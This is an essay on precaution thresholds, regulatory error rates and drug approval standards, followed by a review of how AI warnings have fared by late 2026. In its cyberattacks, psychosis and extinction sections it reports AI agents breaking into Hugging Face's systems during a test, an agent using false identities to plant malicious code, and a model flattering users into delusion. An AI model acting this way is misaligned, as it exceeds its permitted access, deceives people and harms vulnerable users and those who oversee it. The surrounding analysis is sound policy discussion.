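A high share of mistakes can be perfectly acceptable if the mistakes are cheap. Suppose that acting against a suspected hazard costs C, whether or not the hazard is real, and that it prevents harm H if the hazard is real. Call the probability that it is real p. Acting costs C for certain, while waiting costs p × H on average. Acting is therefore better when p × H is greater than C, which is the same as:

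p > C / H

The action threshold is the cost of a precaution divided by the value of the harm it would prevent. If ventilation against K-40 costs £1 million and would prevent cancers valued at £20 million, the threshold is 5 per cent.

Suppose instead that there are twenty solvents, each with a 5 per cent chance of causing those cancers. Ventilating for all twenty would cost £20 million. Leaving them alone would lead, on average, to one set of cancers, which would also cost £20 million. A sound regulator could choose either course, but one that ventilated would be wrong about 19 of the solvents on average. If the chance were 6 per cent, ventilating would be clearly better, and the regulator would still be wrong in 94 per cent of cases.

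This applies only to borderline cases. A regulator also acts on much stronger suspicions, so its overall share of mistakes should be lower than 95 per cent. But where precautions are cheap and the possible harm is great, a regulator that hardly ever imposes a needless restriction is probably failing to act on many hazards that it should.

C has to include all the harm the measure causes, such as the loss of the product's benefits and the dangers of its substitute. Sunstein's objection to the strict precautionary principle then doesn't apply, because the calculation compares risky options instead of forbidding them all.

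### Partial measures, new information and lasting harm

Few measures prevent all the harm. If ventilation would prevent only half of the cancers, its benefit falls to £10 million and its threshold rises to 10 per cent. If a ban would prevent all the cancers but cost £6 million, it would cost £5 million more than ventilation and prevent £10 million more harm. The ban is then the better choice only if K-40 is more likely than not to be dangerous. If the probability of danger is between 10 and 50 per cent, the regulator should order ventilation and leave K-40 on sale.

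Waiting becomes more attractive if it brings information. Suppose again that ventilation prevents all the harm, but that a two-year study would show for certain whether K-40 causes cancer. During the study, a tenth of the harm, worth £2 million, would become unavoidable. Acting now costs £1 million. Waiting costs nothing if K-40 is harmless and £3 million if it is not, because the early harm occurs and the factories still have to buy the ventilation. Acting now is better only if the probability of harm is above one in three, up from one in twenty without the study.

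But regulators can often protect people while they wait. If the factories could prevent the £2 million of early harm by renting fans for the two years for £100,000, the threshold for renting would be 5 per cent again. Renting would remain the best of the three choices until the probability reached 90 per cent, above which buying the ventilation at once would be cheaper.

The imaginary study is also far better than most real ones. If K-40 doubled the rate of a cancer that normally affects one worker in a hundred, a survey of 200 workers would find about four cases instead of two. A standard statistical test would detect that difference only about one time in five. If the cancer took twenty years to appear, most of the harm would be unavoidable by the time the study ended.

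Precaution is easiest to justify when the harm would be irreversible and the regulator could undo the measure. If K-40 caused only skin damage that doctors could fully cure for £5 million, H would be £5 million and the threshold for ventilation would be 20 per cent. The threshold is lower for cancer deaths because nobody can reverse them. If the factories could also resell their ventilation equipment for three-quarters of its price once K-40 had been found safe, a mistake would cost only £250,000 and the threshold would fall to about 1.3 per cent.

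### Talbot Page and his critics

The economist Talbot Page made the best-known argument of this kind in 1978. According to the National Academies' *Dealing with Uncertainty About Risk in Risk Management*, he thought that regulators should minimise the combined expected cost of both errors rather than concentrate on avoiding one of them. To do this, they need to know the cost and probability of each error. They seldom know the probabilities, so Page looked for a rule of thumb.

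Page argued that many environmental risks combine modest benefits with a possible catastrophe, and that for these, "at least a reasonable doubt" about safety should be enough to justify regulation. Requiring harm to be "more likely than not" would be too strict, because under the threshold formula a 50 per cent standard is right only when acting costs half as much as the harm it would prevent. Page's rule suits products that people can easily do without, such as food colourings and CFC spray cans. It has held up well for spray cans, which the United States banned in the year he published it.

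Page also complained that ordinary statistical tests start from the assumption that a chemical is harmless. Adelman agrees but warns that relaxing a test's significance level is not the same as lowering the burden of proof. A result significant at the 5 per cent level would turn up less than 5 per cent of the time if the chemical were harmless. The probability that the chemical is harmful also depends on how plausible the harm was beforehand, so such a result does not make harm 95 per cent likely. According to Adelman, the judges in the 1976 court ruling on leaded petrol confused the two probabilities when they took a 95 per cent confidence level to mean that a scientific fact was at least 95 per cent certain.

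His own proposal is equivalence testing, which assumes the chemical causes more than a stated level of harm unless the data show otherwise. This answers Page's complaint directly. But somebody still has to choose the level, and the maker of a harmless product with few users might never find enough people to study. To rule out a one-in-a-thousand risk, it would need the 3,000 healthy workers.

The National Academies chapter is more critical of Page. It argues that cautious assumptions reliably protect people only under three conditions: one error is much worse than the other, regulators have enough resources to act on every suspicion, and removing one hazard does not create another. The second condition is easy to overlook. An agency with 100 suspect chemicals and enough staff for ten cannot act on every 5 per cent chance. It has to choose the ten where its work would prevent the most harm,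 and some chemicals above the threshold will wait.

The National Academies chapter also objects to sorting chemicals into dangerous and safe. Chemicals differ in potency, and regulators usually set an exposure limit rather than choosing between a ban and nothing. A reduction is easier to justify than a ban, because people give up the least valuable uses first. Small errors in the limit also do little damage, because near the best limit, tightening the rule slightly costs about as much as the harm it prevents. This is a good answer to Page for an ordinary factory chemical, but the chapter accepts that it may not work for climate change or biotechnology, where an error could be far larger.

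The hardest cases are what Page (1981), in *A Framework for Unreasonable Risk in the Toxic Substances Control Act*, calls "zero-infinity" dilemmas, in which the probability of harm is close to zero but the possible harm is enormous. If the harm would be a million times the cost of acting, the threshold for acting is a probability of one in a million. Nobody can tell whether a new chemical has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe or a chance a hundred times smaller, so the formula is unusable here. Page thought that regulators could still act on highly incomplete information if they considered the cost of better information. That is sensible when a test is expensive and a substitute is cheap, but regulators still don't know the probability of harm.

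### Optimal error rates for new drugs

Drug approval suits such calculations better, because trials measure benefits and officials already set explicit error rates. The terms are reversed, however, because a "false positive" (type I error) in a drug trial means approving a drug that does not work, which is a failure of precaution. Needless precaution is the false negative, rejecting a drug that works.

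The conventional standard allows a 2.5 per cent chance of approving a useless drug and often a 20 per cent chance of rejecting a useful one, whatever the disease. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) used Bayesian decision analysis to find the error rates that would do patients the least harm overall. This method weights the harm of each possible outcome by its probability and selects the option with the lowest expected harm.

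They assumed that a drug had an even chance of working. To measure the harm of rejecting a useful drug, they used American figures for deaths and years lived with disability to rate the severity of each disease from 0 to 1, where 1 is death. For the harm of approving a useless drug, they used the average harm from medical side effects, 0.07 on the same scale. They also counted the harm done during the trial, either to patients who take a useless drug or to everyone else who waits for a useful one. They then calculated the trial size and pass mark with the lowest expected harm.

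| Disease | Severity | Best chance of approving a useless drug |
|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% |
| Influenza | 0.20 | 6.0% |
| HIV/AIDS | 0.10 | 2.8% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% |

The conventional 2.5 per cent is therefore much too strict for pancreatic cancer and too lenient for prostate cancer. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) reached similar results in the published version, with 23.9 to 27.8 per cent for pancreatic cancer and 1.2 to 1.5 per cent for prostate cancer. Montazerhodjat and Lo also found that the conventional standard would be best for a mild disease with only 15,000 to 25,000 patients.

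The general pattern is convincing, but the exact percentages depend on generous assumptions. Under the 2015 formula, the best rate for pancreatic cancer falls from 28 to about 14 per cent if the drug has a one-in-five chance of working instead of an even chance and the trial stays the same size. The model also counts the whole burden of the disease as the harm from rejecting a useful drug, although few drugs are complete cures. If a useful drug removed only a tenth of the burden, the rate would fall to about 8 per cent. Both lower rates are still well above 2.5 per cent.

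Regulators have not adopted this approach. The FDA's draft guidance on using Bayesian methods in drug trials is not legally binding. According to *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, the first design method in the guidance is to calibrate a trial to its type I error rate. A company could follow that method and still use the same 2.5 per cent error rate for every disease.

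### A study that could settle the balance

A fair study would start with warnings and trace what happened after each one. Researchers would choose a period that ended long enough ago for slow-developing diseases to have appeared, perhaps 1960 to 1985. They would then search sources printed at the time, such as medical journals, factory inspectors' reports and regulators' bulletins, and record every claim that met their definition of a credible warning. They would need to publish that definition before they began searching, so that nobody could adjust it to include a favourite case.

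A random sample of 300 warnings would give a reasonable estimate of how often warnings are right. If 10 per cent of the sampled warnings proved real, the 95 per cent confidence interval would be roughly 7 to 14 per cent. The sample would give a much worse estimate of the harm, because a few disasters account for most of it. If one warning in 500 concerned something as deadly as asbestos, the sample would be more likely than not to miss every such case. The researchers should therefore include every known disaster on their list, draw a random sample from the rest, and weight the results to match the full list.

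Two panels would judge each case. The first would see only the evidence available when the warning appeared, without the product's name, and estimate the probability of harm. Thalidomide would be recognisable anyway, but most warnings are obscure. The second would study the later evidence and estimate the probability that the hazard was real. A case that the second panel put at 50 per cent would count half as a real hazard and half as a false alarm, so unresolved cases would stay in the total. Neither panel should know what regulators did, and critics and defenders of precaution should each appoint half the members.

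Comparing the panels' estimates would show whether people can tell a strong warning from a weak one at the time. If warnings that the first panel rated at 5 per cent proved real about 5 per cent of the time, regulators could compare such estimates with an action threshold. If the ratings were unrelated to what happened, a threshold would be of little use, however carefully economists worked out C and H.

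A separate team would record when regulators acted and estimate what each measure cost and how much harm it prevented or could have prevented. This would be the slowest part. Hammitt and colleagues needed two full-time assistants for a year to classify their risks and score the rules governing 100 of them, without estimating any costs or harms.

People who accepted all the results could still disagree about how many pounds a life is worth, or whether workers should bear a risk so that customers can save money. Page acknowledged in 1981 that a complete definition of unreasonable risk would have to include fairness as well as expected cost.

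## How have warnings about AI fared so far?

Warnings about AI have a much shorter record than warnings about asbestos or benzene. Warnings about today's kind of system go back only to about 2018, so a harm that takes a long time to appear would not have shown up yet. Five are specific enough to check: that AI would mass-produce fake text, that faked videos would swing elections, that chatbots would harm vulnerable people, that AI would help people make biological weapons, and that it would help them carry out cyberattacks. Warnings that AI could cause human extinction need separate treatment.

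### GPT-2, the model OpenAI held back

In February 2019 OpenAI, which later made ChatGPT, announced GPT-2, a language model (a program trained on huge amounts of text to predict the next word) that could write coherent paragraphs. OpenAI at first released only the smallest of four versions because it feared people would use the larger ones to write fake news, impersonate others in emails or automate abuse on social media. It released the others one at a time, finishing in November.

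OpenAI spent the nine months looking for misuse, according to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019). Its staff watched forums where people had organised disinformation and hate campaigns. Some users discussed misusing GPT-2, apparently because of the press coverage, but they showed little technical skill and the discussion had declined by May. The team found no large-scale misuse, though it said it could not see what governments or skilled criminals were doing.

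The delay probably does not explain the lack of harm. Students at Brown University published a similar model before OpenAI released the full version of GPT-2, and no known wave of misuse followed the full release. The warning about GPT-2 therefore did not come true. Holding the model back was still reasonable, since it delayed the full release by only nine months and OpenAI could end the delay at any time. A release is much harder to undo. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) notes that the image generator Stable Diffusion leaked 12 days after its makers first offered limited access.

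The warning looks more accurate for later models. In May 2024 OpenAI said it had shut down five covert influence campaigns, from Russia, China, Iran and Israel, that had used its models to write posts and articles. None had gained much of an audience. OpenAI had correctly predicted what people would try to do with language models, but it was several years early.

### Deepfakes and elections

In January 2024, with elections due in dozens of countries, the World Economic Forum called misinformation the most severe short-term global risk and said AI was amplifying it. That August the computer scientist Hany Farid wrote that AI-generated misinformation would "definitely impact" the American election, though nobody knew by how much (Farid and McIsaac's *Will AI-Generated Misinformation Impact the Results of the 2024 Presidential Election?*). His prediction is almost impossible to prove wrong because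 it didn't specify the size of the effect.

In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 known political uses of AI in elections around the world in 2024. Half were not meant to deceive anyone, and the deceptive ones would have been cheap to produce without AI. One of the year's most notorious fakes was a recorded call in President Biden's voice that told New Hampshire Democrats not to vote in their primary. Biden won the primary easily, and a regulator fined the consultant responsible $6 million.

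This evidence doesn't measure how many votes changed. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and elections* argues that AI's influence on results was overestimated. Brookings' *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections* agrees that the worst predictions failed, but argues that there is too little data to call the fear false. Brookings is right that the data can't rule out small effects, because a list of 78 examples would not show whether a fake moved a few thousand votes, but the warnings were about much larger effects.

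The US midterms of November 2026 were a harder test. Campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads, more than 3,000 times as much as in 2024, and about 90 per cent of the ads came from Republican-affiliated groups (Deck 2026, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*). Republicans then lost heavily. James Talarico, a Democrat and one of the most deepfaked candidates, won the Senate race in Texas (Javaid 2026, *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*). The election result can't prove the headline's claim that the ads didn't sway voters, since Republicans might have lost by more without them. Still, if AI ads could decide elections by themselves, spending this lopsided should have had some visible effect.

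The warning that deepfakes would swing elections has not been borne out, and safeguards may explain part of this. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) found that influencers and political consultants tended to make their use of AI obvious or promotional, to limit legal trouble and damage to their reputations. The R Street Institute's *Voters Should Prepare for AI Deepfakes Targeting Election Process* counted twenty American states that already had laws on AI election fakes, most of them requiring labels. But *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads* (Ridout and Franz, 2026) found that many of the 2026 ads did not disclose that they used AI, so labels can't be the whole explanation. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Don't Panic Yet* argues that alarm about AI could itself reduce people's trust in democracy.

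### Chatbots and vulnerable users

In August 2023 the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard warned in a journal editorial that chatbots might feed the delusions of people prone to psychosis. He had tried ChatGPT himself and had a "gut feeling", according to Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*. According to the review *The Parallel Consultation*, he reasoned then that chatting with AI feels realistic while few people understand how it works, which leaves room for paranoia. His evidence was about as thin as that in Lucy Deane's report on asbestos dust. He has since pointed to a more specific mechanism. Companies tune chatbots on users' feedback, so the programs learn to agree with people, which is the opposite of what somebody developing a delusion needs.

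Doctors have since recorded cases of psychosis that worsened with chatbot use. In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched the records of 215,712 patients at an American medical centre for mentions of AI and found 28 such cases. The chatbot seemed to have amplified existing symptoms in 18 of them, and to have set off new symptoms in a previously healthy person in only three. The true number of cases is probably higher, because doctors who never asked about chatbots would not have recorded their use. But records like these cannot show that the chatbot was the cause, since people who are becoming ill may also turn to chatbots more.

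OpenAI reported in October 2025 that, in a given week, 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.15 per cent showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent (*Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*). ChatGPT then had about 800 million weekly users, so the second figure means roughly 1.2 million people a week. This does not show that ChatGPT made them suicidal, because about one American adult in twenty has serious thoughts of suicide in any year, and many of them now talk to chatbots. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* (Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the effect of chatbots on young people's suicide risk is unknown.

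In the same post, OpenAI announced safeguards, 26 months after Østergaard's editorial. In a test of difficult mental health conversations, the updated model behaved as the company wanted 92 per cent of the time, compared with 27 per cent for the previous version. OpenAI wrote and scored the test, but the size of the change suggests that much of the earlier unwanted behaviour was avoidable.

On 14 October 2026 eight states sued OpenAI. Iowa alleges that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to hurt themselves or others (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). OpenAI says it has built in protections for children and will keep improving them. The states want penalties and changes to ChatGPT, and some also ask the courts to restrict self-improving AI until its makers can show that it shares human values (Xinhua,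 *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks*). These are still allegations, but lawsuits made the tobacco companies' files public, and these suits could produce better evidence than any hospital's records.

Østergaard's warning is unresolved, though more likely right than wrong. He says he is "quite certain" of a causal link, but adds that his opinion is uninteresting until somebody tests it.

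### Help with biological weapons

In July 2023 Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, told a US Senate committee there was a substantial risk that, within two to three years, AI would enable many more people to carry out large biological attacks. Language models were soon outscoring experts on written tests of laboratory knowledge, but almost nobody had run experiments to test whether the models would help a beginner do laboratory work.

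*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models help novices do laboratory work. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked alone on tasks that resemble the steps of building a virus, using a harmless one. Half, chosen at random, could use only the internet. The rest could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the filters that block dangerous requests switched off, so those filters cannot explain the results.

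Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). People with AI did somewhat better at growing cells, and more of them reached nearly every intermediate step. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource.

The trial is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. Hong and colleagues designed it expecting success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. Because so few people finished, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. When all the tasks are pooled, the best estimate is that the success rate with AI was 1.4 times the rate without it, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. The result also applies only to beginners, not to a trained biologist who needs help with one difficult step.

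Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026) treats that model as having reached the lower of the company's two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, which covers existing kinds of weapon. In November, Anthropic judged that a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the higher threshold, which covers novel weapons. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in capability.

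The warning that AI could help someone make a biological weapon is unresolved. Nobody is known to have made one with AI's help, and the filters may be part of the reason. But very few people have ever tried to make a biological weapon, so a few years without a case would be likely even if the filters did nothing.

### Cyberattacks

Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin and colleagues warned in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) that AI would make cyberattacks cheaper by doing work that used to need skilled people. This has happened. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used its Claude model to attack about thirty organisations, with the model doing most of the work. The hackers got into a small number of the organisations.

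In the summer of 2026, AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, caused two security incidents with no human attacker. During a test by OpenAI, a group of agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They took more than 17,000 actions before Hugging Face contained them, and OpenAI did not realise for several days that its agents were responsible. In a separate incident, an Anthropic agent used false identities to try to plant malicious code in open-source software. Jen Easterly, who led the US government's cybersecurity agency until 2025, describes both incidents in the Oman Observer's *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (2026) and notes that neither did consequential harm.

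The warning has proved right about break-ins, but it is still unresolved for the disasters Easterly fears, such as an attack that cuts off power or clean water. Monitoring by AI companies may have helped prevent such disasters, since Anthropic detected the 2025 campaign and closed the hackers' accounts. But nobody can tell how many attacks would otherwise have succeeded.

| Warning | Verdict at the end of 2026 | Could safeguards explain the missing harm? |
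|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 and fake text (2019) | Not borne out for GPT-2 | Hardly, since the full release changed little |
| Deepfakes swinging elections (2024) | Not borne out | Only in part |
| Chatbots feeding delusions (2023) | Unresolved, leaning towards borne out | They came after the first reported cases |
| AI help with biological weapons (2023) | Unresolved | Not in the trial, possibly elsewhere |
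| AI-assisted cyberattacks (2018) | Borne out for break-ins, unresolved for disasters | Possibly |

Both warnings that failed were about persuading large numbers of people. Fake text and pictures were already cheap to produce, so lowering the cost further may not have mattered much. But five famous cases are far too few to establish a pattern.

### Right about capabilities, wrong about harm

Critics who dismiss warnings about AI as hype have mostly been wrong about the pace of progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with actual progress over the previous 18 months. The general public and superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. In a December 2024 survey, the median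 AI researcher did not expect AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, until about 2054. OpenAI announced an AI solution to one in September 2026, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

Todd co-founded a careers charity that encourages people to work on the risks of AI, so he has an interest in this conclusion, but he also criticises his own forecasts. He expected AI to score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94 per cent by September. Forecasts over shorter periods have been more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast for that year was almost exactly right on FrontierMath but 20 percentage points too low on a test of hacking skill.

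A forecaster can be right about what AI can do and still be wrong about the damage it will cause. A capability causes harm only if somebody wants to misuse it (or the system goes wrong by itself), the attempt gets past existing defences, and it works outside a test. Experts and superforecasters predicted that 27 per cent of the beginners with AI would complete the core tasks in the biology trial, and 5 per cent did. So people who had underestimated AI's test scores overestimated how much it would help in the laboratory. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on jobs or economic output by now, even though AI improved faster than they thought it would.

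Harm can fall as capability rises. Most of the 28 psychosis cases came after the release of GPT-4o, a model known for flattering its users. In simulated conversations, a later and more capable OpenAI model was more likely to challenge a delusion.

### Why extinction warnings stay unresolved

In May 2023 hundreds of AI researchers and executives, including the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The statement gave no date or probability, so nothing that has happened since could confirm or refute it.

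More precise warnings are hardly easier to score. Suppose that in May 2023 one person put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 10 per cent, spread evenly over the years, and another put it at zero. The first forecast implied a 99.5 per cent chance that humanity would survive until now, and the second 100 per cent. Someone who thought the two equally credible then should now favour the second by 50.1 to 49.9. Survival counts against anyone who gave even odds of extinction by 2028, but few people were that specific. If a warning of extinction came true, nobody would be left to record it, so people can only ever observe that it has not happened yet.

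The Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in 2022 in which 169 experts and superforecasters predicted both short-term events and the risk of human extinction. By 2025, 38 of the short-term questions had answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that accuracy on those questions had almost no correlation with people's views on extinction. Optimists and pessimists had forecast about equally well, so their short-term records give little reason to trust one group over the other on extinction.

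The other AI warnings do not settle the question of extinction risk either. Deepfakes did not swing elections because voters were hard to persuade, which is irrelevant to whether people could control systems far more capable than today's. The break-in at Hugging Face is more relevant because it shows that AI agents can do serious things their makers did not intend and did not notice. Most arguments for extinction risk depend on agents being able to do this, but they also depend on people being unable to stop them, and Hugging Face stopped these agents.

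## What does the record imply for precaution about AI?

People who want governments to regulate AI early often cite asbestos, tobacco and leaded petrol. Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. Regulators have erred mainly by acting too late.
2. AI resembles the hazards on which they acted too late.
3. Acting early on AI would cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent.
4. Governments should therefore lean towards acting early on AI.

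Nobody has shown that delay is a more common error than acting on a false alarm, because nobody has counted both in the same set of warnings. There is good evidence that some delays killed enormous numbers of people and had similar causes in different industries. Delay is therefore a serious danger for AI policy, though not necessarily the likelier mistake. The argument for acting early also depends on a premise about cost that advocates seldom state. That cost could vary widely, since "acting early" could mean anything from filling in a form to halting an industry.

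### When waiting for evidence prevents evidence

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) warns that a government that insists on strong evidence before it acts may never get it. Companies disclose what suits them, and Microsoft never published a report explaining why its Bing chatbot threatened some users in early 2023. Some harms are also harder to measure than others, and a new kind of disaster leaves no evidence until it happens. The space shuttle Challenger, for example, flew nine successful missions before it exploded.

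They add that industries facing regulation often call for more research to gain time. They print a doctor's testimony from a 1965 hearing on tobacco beside a 2024 letter against SB 1047, a Californian bill on catastrophic risks from AI that the governor later vetoed, and invite readers to guess which is which. The two do sound alike, but that proves little, because someone who correctly doubted that coffee caused pancreatic cancer could have used the same words.

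Casper and colleagues' proposal for process rules is more persuasive than the comparison with tobacco. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with AI, as a ban on an ingredient limits what food makers may sell. Process rules govern how developers go about it, as requirements for nutrition labels do for food makers. Casper and colleagues argue that weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule but is a reason to adopt process rules, because these produce evidence. They list 15, including registration of the most advanced models, risk assessments by outsiders, protection for whistleblowers and reports of serious incidents. By their count, in February 2025 the EU had nine of the 15 fully in place and the United States had one, a government institute for AI safety.

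This is probably the best argument for early action on AI, because it holds even if most of the warnings turn out to be wrong. But information only protects people if somebody acts on it. The committee that cleared leaded petrol asked for long-term research, and the government did not pursue it. Legislators could also come to believe that a reporting law had dealt with AI, as British legislators believed the 1931 dust rules had dealt with asbestos.

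### The worst outcome, a legal duty and the price of delay

Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, would go beyond gathering evidence. When a new technology carries a real but unmeasurable chance of catastrophe, he recommends "maximin", which means choosing the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. A rule that makes human extinction less likely meets this standard even if nobody can quantify the risk.

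Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who studied the election deepfakes, think that estimates of extinction risk are meaningless because there is no past data to base them on. Tokson replies that forecasters can split the danger into steps that have precedents. Developers would have to build AI more capable than people and fail to align its goals with human interests, and the less capable species would have to die out. Forecasters can estimate the probability of each step and multiply the results, but this also compounds any errors. If each of the three steps could be anywhere from 20 to 80 per cent likely, the result could range from just under 1 per cent to 51 per cent. Tokson also says that most AI experts put the risk at 10 per cent or more. In a survey of 2,778 AI researchers published in January 2024, between 38 and 51 per cent did, depending on the wording of the question.

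A deeper problem is that maximin ignores how likely each outcome is and gives no guidance when every policy has the same worst case. An opponent of regulation can imagine that it hands the lead to a reckless government, which then builds the fatal system, so that extinction is the worst outcome with or without regulation. Sunstein's objection to strict precaution works in much the same way. Tokson partly avoids this problem by requiring the risk to be more than trivial and accepting that regulation may be unjustified if its costs probably outweigh its benefits, but this brings back the probabilities that maximin leaves out.

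Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, claim that states already have a legal duty to reduce the risk of extinction from AI. They base this duty on the precautionary principle, which they consider a general principle of international law, and on the right to life, which obliges governments to protect people from threats as well as not to kill them. The International Court of Justice's 2025 opinion on climate change supports this argument a little, though it concerned a harm whose cause scientists had established. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that there is no scientific consensus on whether AI threatens extinction, and that lawyers still debate what the precautionary principle requires. Even if the duty exists, a government could arguably meet it with either a reporting law or a ban, so the duty gives little guidance on which to choose.

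Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, give a more practical reason to act early. When a failure can spread between connected systems, the harm from delay often multiplies, while the burden of a precaution grows only in proportion to how long it lasts. If the damage doubles every week, waiting four weeks makes it sixteen times as large, but keeping a safeguard for four weeks is only four times the burden of keeping it for one. They compare this to closing borders in a pandemic, which works much better early on. The reasoning applies well to a fault in AI software that runs power or water systems, but much less well to chatbots and delusions, since one user's delusion does not usually spread to the next.

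### What early rules can cost

The harm from caution can compound too, if caution slows economic growth. In *Rules for Robots*, a 2023 paper for the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute, Broughel argues that regulation itself creates risks, above all by stifling innovations that would save lives. His example is golden rice, although precaution was only one cause of its delay. Like the Wildavskys, he prefers resilience, a strategy in which society grows richer and deals with harms as they appear.

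He supports this with eight scenarios for AI that matches people's abilities in most areas. Resilience is the better strategy in four of them and prevention in none, so he makes resilience the default. However, those four are the ones where such AI is impossible, the risk is benign or no policy would work. In the other four, where the danger is real and a policy could reduce it, he says either strategy might be better. His count also ignores how likely each scenario is, and progress since 2023 has made it much less likely that such AI is impossible.

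Broughel is more convincing when he criticizes "Pascal's mugging", the argument that any sacrifice is justified to remove the remotest chance of human extinction. He would require evidence that the problem exists and that the proposed solution would work. But he accepts strict controls where harm is fairly likely, devastating and irreversible, such as on software that would make dangerous pathogens easy to produce. On that subject, he and Tokson may differ only about how much evidence to require.

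Bronwyn Howell objects more to the kind of rule than to its timing. In *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024), published by the conservative American Enterprise Institute, she argues that the EU's AI Act treats AI somewhat like medicines, requiring testing and approval before high-risk uses reach the market. She thinks such frameworks suit older systems, which work differently from language models, and that rules for particular applications would manage language models' risks better. That seems right for hiring software or medical advice. But OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, before anyone had deployed them for any application.

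Older technologies show how a first law can go wrong. Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865 required someone to walk ahead of every self-propelled road vehicle with a red flag, and set speed limits of four miles an hour in the country and two in towns. The rule was defensible for steam traction engines, which could weigh 14 tons and had already killed people. But it also covered the light motor cars of the 1880s and 1890s, and the speed limits lasted until 1896. Some commentators say Britain lost its early lead in cars because of the law. That can be only partly true, since practical petrol cars did not exist for the law's first twenty years. As with the swine flu vaccine, the worse mistake was sticking with the decision after the facts had changed.

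The US Steamboat Act of 1838 was too vague. It required safe boilers and "suitable" lifeboats but defined neither, and it left local judges to appoint the inspectors. People who understood boilers tended to have money in the business, so few inspectors were both qualified and independent. Boilers kept exploding, and in 1852 Congress set requirements for materials, pressure tests and engineers' licences. In 1871 it created a national inspection service. The Meat Inspection Act of 1906 was stricter from the start, but the largest meatpackers came to support it, partly because taxpayers would pay for the inspections and small rivals would find the rules harder to meet.

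The laws on exploding boilers and filthy meat dealt with proven dangers, so they can't show whether to act on a suspected one. They suggest that the first law on a new technology will need rewriting, which is a reason to start with rules that are easy to change.

### Jensen Huang and the European reports

Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, says in Axios' *Jensen Huang is AI's anti-doom evangelist* (2026) that scaring workers and companies away from AI is the greater danger. He asks policymakers not to restrict AI over scenarios that have not materialised. In September he put the chance of an AI doomsday at zero, according to Hong (2026), in *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*.

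That month Huang also told the podcaster Ezra Klein that fear of losing future jobs to AI could put young people off going to college. This is plausible, though hard to measure. He dismissed as unscientific the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 per cent chance of societal collapse. Scribner (2026) points out in *Enough predictions* that Hinton had himself called such figures a "wild guess". But Huang's estimate of zero has no better basis, and he has a large financial interest in the answer because he sells most of his chips to companies building AI.

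Huang's proposals on safety are stricter than his tone suggests. Dina (2026), in *'Don't ship the product'*, reports that he saw two engineering problems in the Hugging Face break-in: how to isolate agents properly during tests, and how to tell the software which ways of reaching its goal are off limits. He said that a company should not ship a product that is not ready, and that if labs cannot contain their experiments, "we have to shut the labs down". He also said that Nvidia puts about 80 per cent of its effort into verification, whereas most AI labs put 80 per cent into capability. He supports outside auditors. His position is close to the version of the precautionary principle that requires the maker to prove safety first, except that the maker decides when it has done so.

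*Late Lessons, Jensen Huang and AI* (Maynard, 2026) compares Huang's position with both volumes of the European Environment Agency's reports. Andrew Maynard, a risk scientist, commissioned and reviewed this collection of analyses, but he prepared it with extensive help from the AI model Claude. Anthropic, which makes Claude, has a stake in the dispute, so it is safer to consult the reports themselves.

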